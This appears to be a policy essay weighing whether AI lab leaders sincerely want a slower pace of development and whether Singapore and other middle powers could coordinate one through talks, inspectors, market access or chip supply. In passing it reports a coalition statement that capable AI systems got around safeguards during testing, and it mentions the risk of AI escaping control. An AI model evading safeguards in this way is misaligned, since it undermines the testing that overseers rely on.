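The plan had three steps, but Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first. In that step, every frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) describes the last two steps as requests to everyone else.

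Evaluators can only check whether a company is slowing down, and Karpf doubts they would do even that effectively. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei used as his model, have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines. Karpf expects evaluators at an AI company to earn far less than the staff they work beside and eventually to apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

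Anthropic kept this promise. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, and METR had published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's redactions to that assessment support Karpf's worry about independence. But Amodei asked in June for government power to block models, and in September he called on governments to make other companies admit evaluators, so Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself.

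In November, Amodei went further and proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves and rules for pacing the frontier more generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. Both positions could cost Anthropic money. They are also hard to reconcile with Hashim's description of the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers by October. Hashim thought the bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous release. The draft may have reflected an earlier position, or what Anthropic thought Congress would pass.

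In the same essay, Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In June, his company had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause and said it expected to join one under the right conditions. Hassabis had told Chang in January that he thought he would advocate a pause if everyone joined. By the autumn, the two men had moved closer together on slowing development, but they seem to have disagreed about pausing it.

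### Marketing or the pressure of competition

Sceptics think warnings about AI are good for business, because a product that might take over the internet sounds powerful and a CEO who worries in public looks more trustworthy. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as "a positioning statement". Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking about a $30 trillion market, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. He adds that the proposed rules would all benefit Anthropic by making competitors adopt practices it already follows.

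This account explains why the promises were so much smaller than the warnings, and why the company went ahead with its listing. It explains the February policy less well. If safety was mainly a marketing message, the promise to pause was the best part of it, and Anthropic could have kept advertising it until keeping it would have hurt the company. Giving it up early invited bad publicity. Anthropic probably expected that it would really have to choose between the promise and the race, and decided early to stay in the race.

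The claim about hurting rivals is only partly right. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the two state laws that Amodei supported, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall short of the frontier. These rules wouldn't crush small competitors, but they could hurt large companies with weaker safety practices, and Hassabis's tests could keep some Chinese models out of the American market. Anyone who sincerely feared dangerous models would want to test Chinese models too, so the design of the rules is weak evidence of motive.

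The more sympathetic account is that both men are trapped by competition. It explains why Amodei refused to slow down alone, why his company withdrew its pledge and why both men kept turning to the US government. It also explains why Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 in February to Claude Fable 5.1 by the day of the September essay, and why Google kept releasing stronger Gemini models. But sceptics would have predicted the same thing, and neither man had said he would stop, so the releases don't help much in choosing between the two accounts.

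Competition doesn't explain why Amodei asked for mild laws in January, because a strict one would have bound his American rivals too. It also doesn't explain why Hassabis's essay contains no conditional promise. He could have said that Google DeepMind would slow down by a certain amount if named competitors verifiably did the same. If they refused, DeepMind would not have had to slow down. Anthropic had come close to making such a promise in June, though without naming an amount. Hassabis may not have been free to speak for Google, which owns his company and has its own political interests. In January, Transformer reported that Google and Meta were funding a new $10 million campaign group to support "pragmatic" candidates for California's legislature.

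Some evidence suggests that Anthropic will risk money for a principle. Transformer reported in the same issue that the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over a $200 million contract because it didn't want the military to use its models for autonomous weapons targeting or domestic surveillance. Amodei also wrote in January that people had warned him to stop criticising government policy in case it hurt the company. He added that Anthropic's value had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been doing so, so the criticism had evidently not cost it much.

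Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. This view lies between the two accounts and fits the record better than either. Amodei has admitted to something like it. In February, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported him as saying that the company struggled to balance safety with profits. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown on those terms would require him to give up very little. Less is known about Hassabis, who has been at least as consistent but has risked less.

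Whether Hassabis and Amodei support the SAFE AI Act would be a better test of their Davos statements than anything they did in 2026. The act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow at every American frontier developer, so neither man could object that his domestic rivals would race ahead. Either could still object that China would, but the United States could stay ahead for a while at the "slightly slower pace" that Hassabis wanted.

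## The proposal that Singapore and other middle powers coordinate a slowdown

The SAFE AI Act would not bind Chinese developers, and in 2026 several writers in Singapore looked to middle powers for help with international coordination. Middle powers are states with diplomatic or economic weight, other than the United States and China. Carney had told them at Davos that they were not powerless. Few of them have a frontier developer of their own, so they would have to change the decisions of the US and Chinese governments and the companies.

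### The articles from Singapore

*Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?* (Richardson and Plueckebaum, 2026) made the most direct case for a Singaporean role. The Business Times, a Singapore newspaper, published it on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier. Miro Plueckebaum founded and runs the Singapore AI Safety Hub. He and Zac Richardson thought the American CEOs' calls for a slower pace were sincere, and welcomed Amodei's and Altman's support for auditors inside their companies. But they saw a serious conflict between the companies' safety commitments and their commercial incentives, which self-policing could not resolve. They argued that the whole world could pace AI development together if somebody created methods, trusted by every side, for checking compliance with an agreement. They presented Singapore as a possible "convenor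 and testbed", a country that brings the parties together and lets them try out inspection methods.

Richardson and Plueckebaum link to another opinion article in the same newspaper, titled roughly "Lab leaders want to slow down AI. Someone needs to help them". Hashim made a similar argument in January but doubted that anyone could help the lab leaders.

Cher (2026), in *As AI firms call for accountability and limits, an opportunity beckons*, quotes Bo An of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, who supported a slowdown only where people were losing the ability to control AI and warned that "a delay alone achieves little". Anthony Tung of the National University of Singapore told Cher that nobody had specified when a company should stop or what evidence would let it continue. A middle power such as Singapore could draft those conditions even if it had no advanced chips.

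Alex Capri, who teaches at the same university's business school, had given middle powers a broader task in an essay of 20 February, *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026). The essay mentions Davos only for Amodei's warnings about rapid development and global security, not for the remarks about a slower pace. Capri thinks the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma in military AI and have both put national advantage first. He therefore assigns the work of building international safety institutions to a group that does not include Singapore: Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy and the Nordic countries, with Australia, Canada and Japan in important supporting roles and India as a possible addition.

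Capri wants these countries to hire well-paid experts, agree on shared evaluations and transparency rules, and deal directly with the American AI companies. He writes that they should keep trying to involve China but work with Silicon Valley first because of mistrust of Beijing. Working with one side first would be a poor start for a country that hopes to inspect both, which is why Richardson and Plueckebaum's plan needs a country outside the Western alliances.

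Like Hassabis, Capri takes CERN as a model. European governments share CERN's particle collider because none of them wanted to pay for one alone. A shared laboratory would give middle powers expertise, but it would not give the leading AI companies a reason to slow down, because they already have their own data centres.

### Hosting talks

A host needs diplomats who can steer a difficult negotiation and working relations with both governments. Singapore and Switzerland have both. Asia News Network's *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore* reports two examples that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave of his country's work as a bridge-builder. Rena Lee presided over the negotiations for the High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in international waters, and Burhan Gafoor chaired a UN working group on cyber-security that reached consensus among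 the major powers.

These successes came slowly. Negotiators adopted the High Seas Treaty in June 2023, but it took effect only in January 2026. A host also can't make the parties keep their promises. Singapore hosted Trump's first meeting with Kim Jong Un in June 2018, where Kim promised to work towards denuclearisation, but North Korea still has its nuclear weapons.

Singapore has already brought American and Chinese AI researchers together, at an April 2025 conference whose participants included scientists from Berkeley, MIT and Tsinghua University. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the resulting Singapore Consensus, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore continues efforts to align international AI governance frameworks* lists its three research areas: assessing risks, building systems that meet their specifications, and monitoring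 and controlling them afterwards. The first area includes better measurement and support for third-party audits, both of which an enforceable slowdown would need. A second edition in 2026 concentrated on autonomous agents, society's resilience and models that anyone can download, according to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*.

The Consensus is an agreement about what to study. Its contributors spoke for themselves, so it commits no government or company to anything. It does show that Chinese and American scientists will work on a common text in Singapore. (Plueckebaum attended the 2025 conference, so he is not a detached judge of what the country can do.)

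Talks would help most if the United States and China are in an assurance game, because each could become more confident that the other would hold back. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, so they have little need for a neutral country to bring them together. American and Chinese engineers might need one, because someone has to settle how to count chips or define a training run, and those discussions can continue when relations between the leaders worsen. Companies could also meet in Singapore, but American antitrust law could still apply to what they agreed there.

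### Supplying inspectors

Inspectors from a third country could examine evidence that the United States and China hide from each other, such as the kind Anthropic redacted from METR's report, and publish only their verdict. Both governments would have to trust the inspectors' skill and discretion.

Few countries have both skill and neutrality. Britain's AI Security Institute has years of experience with frontier models, but Britain is an American ally. Switzerland is neutral but has no comparable institute. Singapore falls between the two. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) describes a programme, due to start in the third quarter of 2026, to accredit outside firms that test AI systems in fields such as healthcare, finance and hiring. It would be the first of its kind in Asia. But checking whether a hospital's AI works is very different from finding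 a hidden training run, so Singapore would have to train or recruit people to find hidden runs.

Coordination could start with a trial. One team would hide a training run among ordinary work in a Singapore data centre, and a joint American and Chinese team would try to find it. Both governments would learn how often the detection method works, and so how large the penalty for cheating would have to be, without opening any of their own sites. A government might also conclude from the result that the method isn't ready, which is better to discover before signing a treaty.

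### Setting terms for market access

Hosts and inspectors can help only parties that want an agreement. A government with a large market could pressure companies that don't want one by barring them from selling their models there unless they keep to an agreed pace.

The European Union is the obvious candidate. Since August 2026 its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The Act sets no limit on the pace of development, so the EU would have to add one.

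The prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of how large the market would have to be. A company that races while its rival slows down gets 4 points, compared with 3 if it slows down too. Suppose the points stand for revenue, and a company that races loses access to a share *s* of its market. Racing alone now earns it 4(1 − *s*), which is less than 3 if *s* is above 25%. If both companies race, each gets 1 − *s*, which is better than the 0 it would get by slowing down alone. A large enough threat therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a company should slow down if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above (1 − *s*)/(3*s*).

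| Share of revenue a racing company loses | How sure it must be that its rival will slow down |
|---|---|
| 20% | No level of confidence is enough |
| 26% | 95% |
| 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% |

Singapore produces about 0.5% of the world's output, and the EU less than a fifth. If AI revenue followed output, neither could change the game alone, and a fine of 3% would be far too small. The countries Capri names, including India, produce roughly a quarter, which puts them close to the minimum. The EU plus Britain, Japan, India, Canada, South Korea and Australia produces about a third.

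Even a third may not be enough, because companies are also racing to reach AGI first, and one might give up foreign sales for a few years to win. A ban on sales would also deprive businesses in the countries imposing it of the best AI, so the threat is credible only if those countries' governments can withstand complaints at home.

Britain could also pass a law limiting the research DeepMind does there, since DeepMind is a British company headquartered in London. But on its own, such a law would impose the kind of unilateral slowdown that Hassabis and Amodei both rejected, and Google could move the work to California.

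### Controlling a supply-chain chokepoint

A few middle powers make things that frontier developers can't easily get elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory they need, and Japan supplies specialised chemicals and equipment. Singapore has chip factories but doesn't control any part of the supply chain that is as hard to replace.

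An article by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that middle powers use this leverage to secure access to American frontier models. They would keep supplying the United States in exchange for equal commercial terms, and would prepare to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refused. The article describes this as far outside what politicians now consider acceptable. If the United States still seemed to be heading for total dominance, the article recommends that middle powers first demand a pause or a slowdown. Washington might refuse, since pausing has large downsides if the risk of AI escaping control is low.

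The two demands conflict. Selling more equipment to China would speed up Chinese development, and buying guaranteed access to each new American model gives a country a reason to want new models sooner. To slow both sides down, the suppliers would have to restrict supplies to both countries, which would extend to the United States the chip policy Amodei supports for China.

The effect would also be gradual, because chips that companies already own would keep working. Based on rough figures for a complete freeze on training compute, a cut in chip supply would slow AI progress by at most about 38% at first. Companies could reduce the slowdown further by moving chips from serving customers to training models.

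The suppliers have a lot to lose if they threaten to withhold supplies. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts. Singapore, Japan and South Korea also belong to Pax Silica, a US-led group launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI and chips, so they have agreed to work with Washington on the same supplies.

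### Acting as a bloc

Most of these states are easy to pressure or buy off individually. Each would also gain by keeping its own access to American models while the others confronted Washington, so a bloc of middle powers has its own prisoner's dilemma. A reader of Forethought's article asked whether the countries would stay together or make separate deals with the United States.

Damazo-Santos (2025) reported that Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, called in May 2025 for a "coalition of the willing" to build guardrails, because he thought AI could not be left to competition alone. In September 2026 Singapore joined a coalition led by Finland and Norway. The coalition's statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), warns that capable AI systems had recently got around safeguards during testing. The signatories wanted mandatory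 safety tests, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) points out that the United States and China were not among the signatories. Their absence limits what the signatories can enforce, but the 21 governments agreed on a text within days of Amodei's essay, much less time than a treaty would take.

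Later meetings brought in more participants and kept to similar measures. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments, researchers and leading AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The stated aim of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) is to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". Two weeks later, a UN summit in Barbados called for human-centred, well-governed AI development with more evenly shared benefits, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*.

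Tests and incident reports don't limit the pace of development, though they could give governments the evidence to trigger a slowdown. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, asked for a slowdown at a session on middle powers during India's AI summit in early 2026. He added that private investors now had little influence over the leading companies, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. That weakens the case for another of Forethought's ideas, that middle powers buy large stakes in AI companies in return for guaranteed access.

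### Singapore's neutrality

American and Chinese AI companies use Singapore as a base. In *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, Ang (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind opened applied AI laboratories there within a year, Anthropic advertised local jobs, and Tencent expanded its investment. Singapore's officials therefore already deal with firms that an agreement between the companies would affect.

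Ang also describes how China and the US have each overridden Singapore's position between them. Manus AI, a start-up with Chinese origins, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and sold itself to Meta for $2 billion that December. In April 2026 Beijing ordered the companies to undo the sale, on the grounds that Manus still had operations in China. In June the US barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models, with no exemption for Singapore. If Beijing can act against a company because of its Chinese origins and Washington can cut off access to a model overnight, both might also put pressure on inspectors in Singapore.

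Singapore's membership of Pax Silica makes its position harder to explain to Beijing. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why a member of an American chip coalition should judge whether China has hidden any chips. Pax Silica is a supply-chain group, though, not a military alliance, and Singapore has kept close ties with China while hosting American naval ships for decades. A mixed team of inspectors from Singapore and people chosen by each side would ease the problem.

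### Whether the guard rails must come from Washington and Beijing

Straits Times journalist Irene Tham thinks middle powers can do little to bring about a slowdown. In *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?*, Tham (2026) responded to Anthropic's June statement and accepted its account of the danger. But she called a coordinated slowdown "impossible" because rivals would carry on and training is easy to hide. She expected the planned stock market listings of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX to make competition fiercer. She considered Europe's AI Act a solid law but little consolation, because Europe was hardly a key player in the race. A commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS) similarly called a pause "structurally unlikely".

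Tham is right that an agreement without the United States and China would not slow the leading developers. Richardson and Plueckebaum don't deny this in their proposal, since a convenor's role is to bring other countries together. Tham's argument from history is weaker. She takes the 2019 collapse of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles as proof that such agreements are fragile, but it had been in force for 31 years, more than three times as long as a slowdown to Hassabis's timeline would need to last.

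Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, both served on the UN's advisory body on AI. *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes an international AI agency that a coalition of willing states could set up first. Possible members include Singapore, Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. Chesterman and Hall call the United States and China indispensable in the long run but don't want them to delay the start.

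Their agency would collect evidence, support common testing standards and provide a trusted place to share information about risks. It would not license every model, so it wouldn't slow development by itself. But if an accident persuaded Washington and Beijing to slow down, trained staff and agreed methods would already be in place. Preparing in vain would do little harm compared with having to build an inspectorate during an emergency.

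### Dependence on the great powers

In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), published days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. The June ban on foreign users supports his argument. A government whose hospitals, banks and armed forces run on American models will hesitate to threaten the country that supplies them, and will hesitate more as the models improve.

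Forethought replies that the United States also depends on other countries. American companies want foreign customers, and the United States needs foreign chips to stay ahead of China. The more widely a country uses frontier AI, the more revenue an American company loses if Washington cuts that country off. That gives middle powers some influence today, but Forethought expects it to shrink as the United States pulls ahead, so they would have to use it early.

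Rachman's objection applies fully to a chip embargo or a ban on sales, where a middle power acts against a great power's wishes. It matters much less for hosting and inspection, which happen only if both great powers agree. Singapore is better suited to those roles, but they can't create the political will for a slowdown.

### What Singapore itself wants

Singapore's government has not asked for a slowdown. Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He suggested a broad UN treaty on AI safeguards, like the one on climate change, and perhaps a body that would do for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. He compared safeguards to the brakes that let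 someone drive a fast car safely, and said rules would give people the confidence to move faster. Two days earlier, Tan Kiat How, a minister for digital development, told a forum that countries could find common ground on evaluating AI, reporting incidents and keeping communication open (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

Ruling out a halt does not rule out a slower pace, which an agency with inspectors could one day verify. But Richardson and Plueckebaum are asking Singapore to help coordinate a slowdown that its ministers have not endorsed.

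Singapore also has a lot invested in AI. OpenAI committed 300 million Singapore dollars (about $234 million) to Singapore's AI industry in May 2026, and the government is spending a billion on AI infrastructure and skills, Ang reports. *Singapore’s AI push needs a defensive shield to protect workers* (Khanna, 2026) describes tax incentives and training programmes in that year's budget. If a slowdown reduced the companies' revenue, some of this investment might disappear.

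However, Singapore earns more from using AI than from developing frontier models. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said in May that it could not outspend the biggest spenders and would compete on trust instead (Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). She has compared Singapore to an air hub that makes no aircraft but still has to care whether they are safe. In CNA's *‘Trading chaos for reliability’* (2026), the founder of an AI start-up predicts that existing tools would become faster, cheaper and more consistent under a slowdown. Singapore's businesses would be using those tools, so a modest slowdown might hurt the country less than its ministers fear, and less than it would hurt the American companies that have to agree to it.
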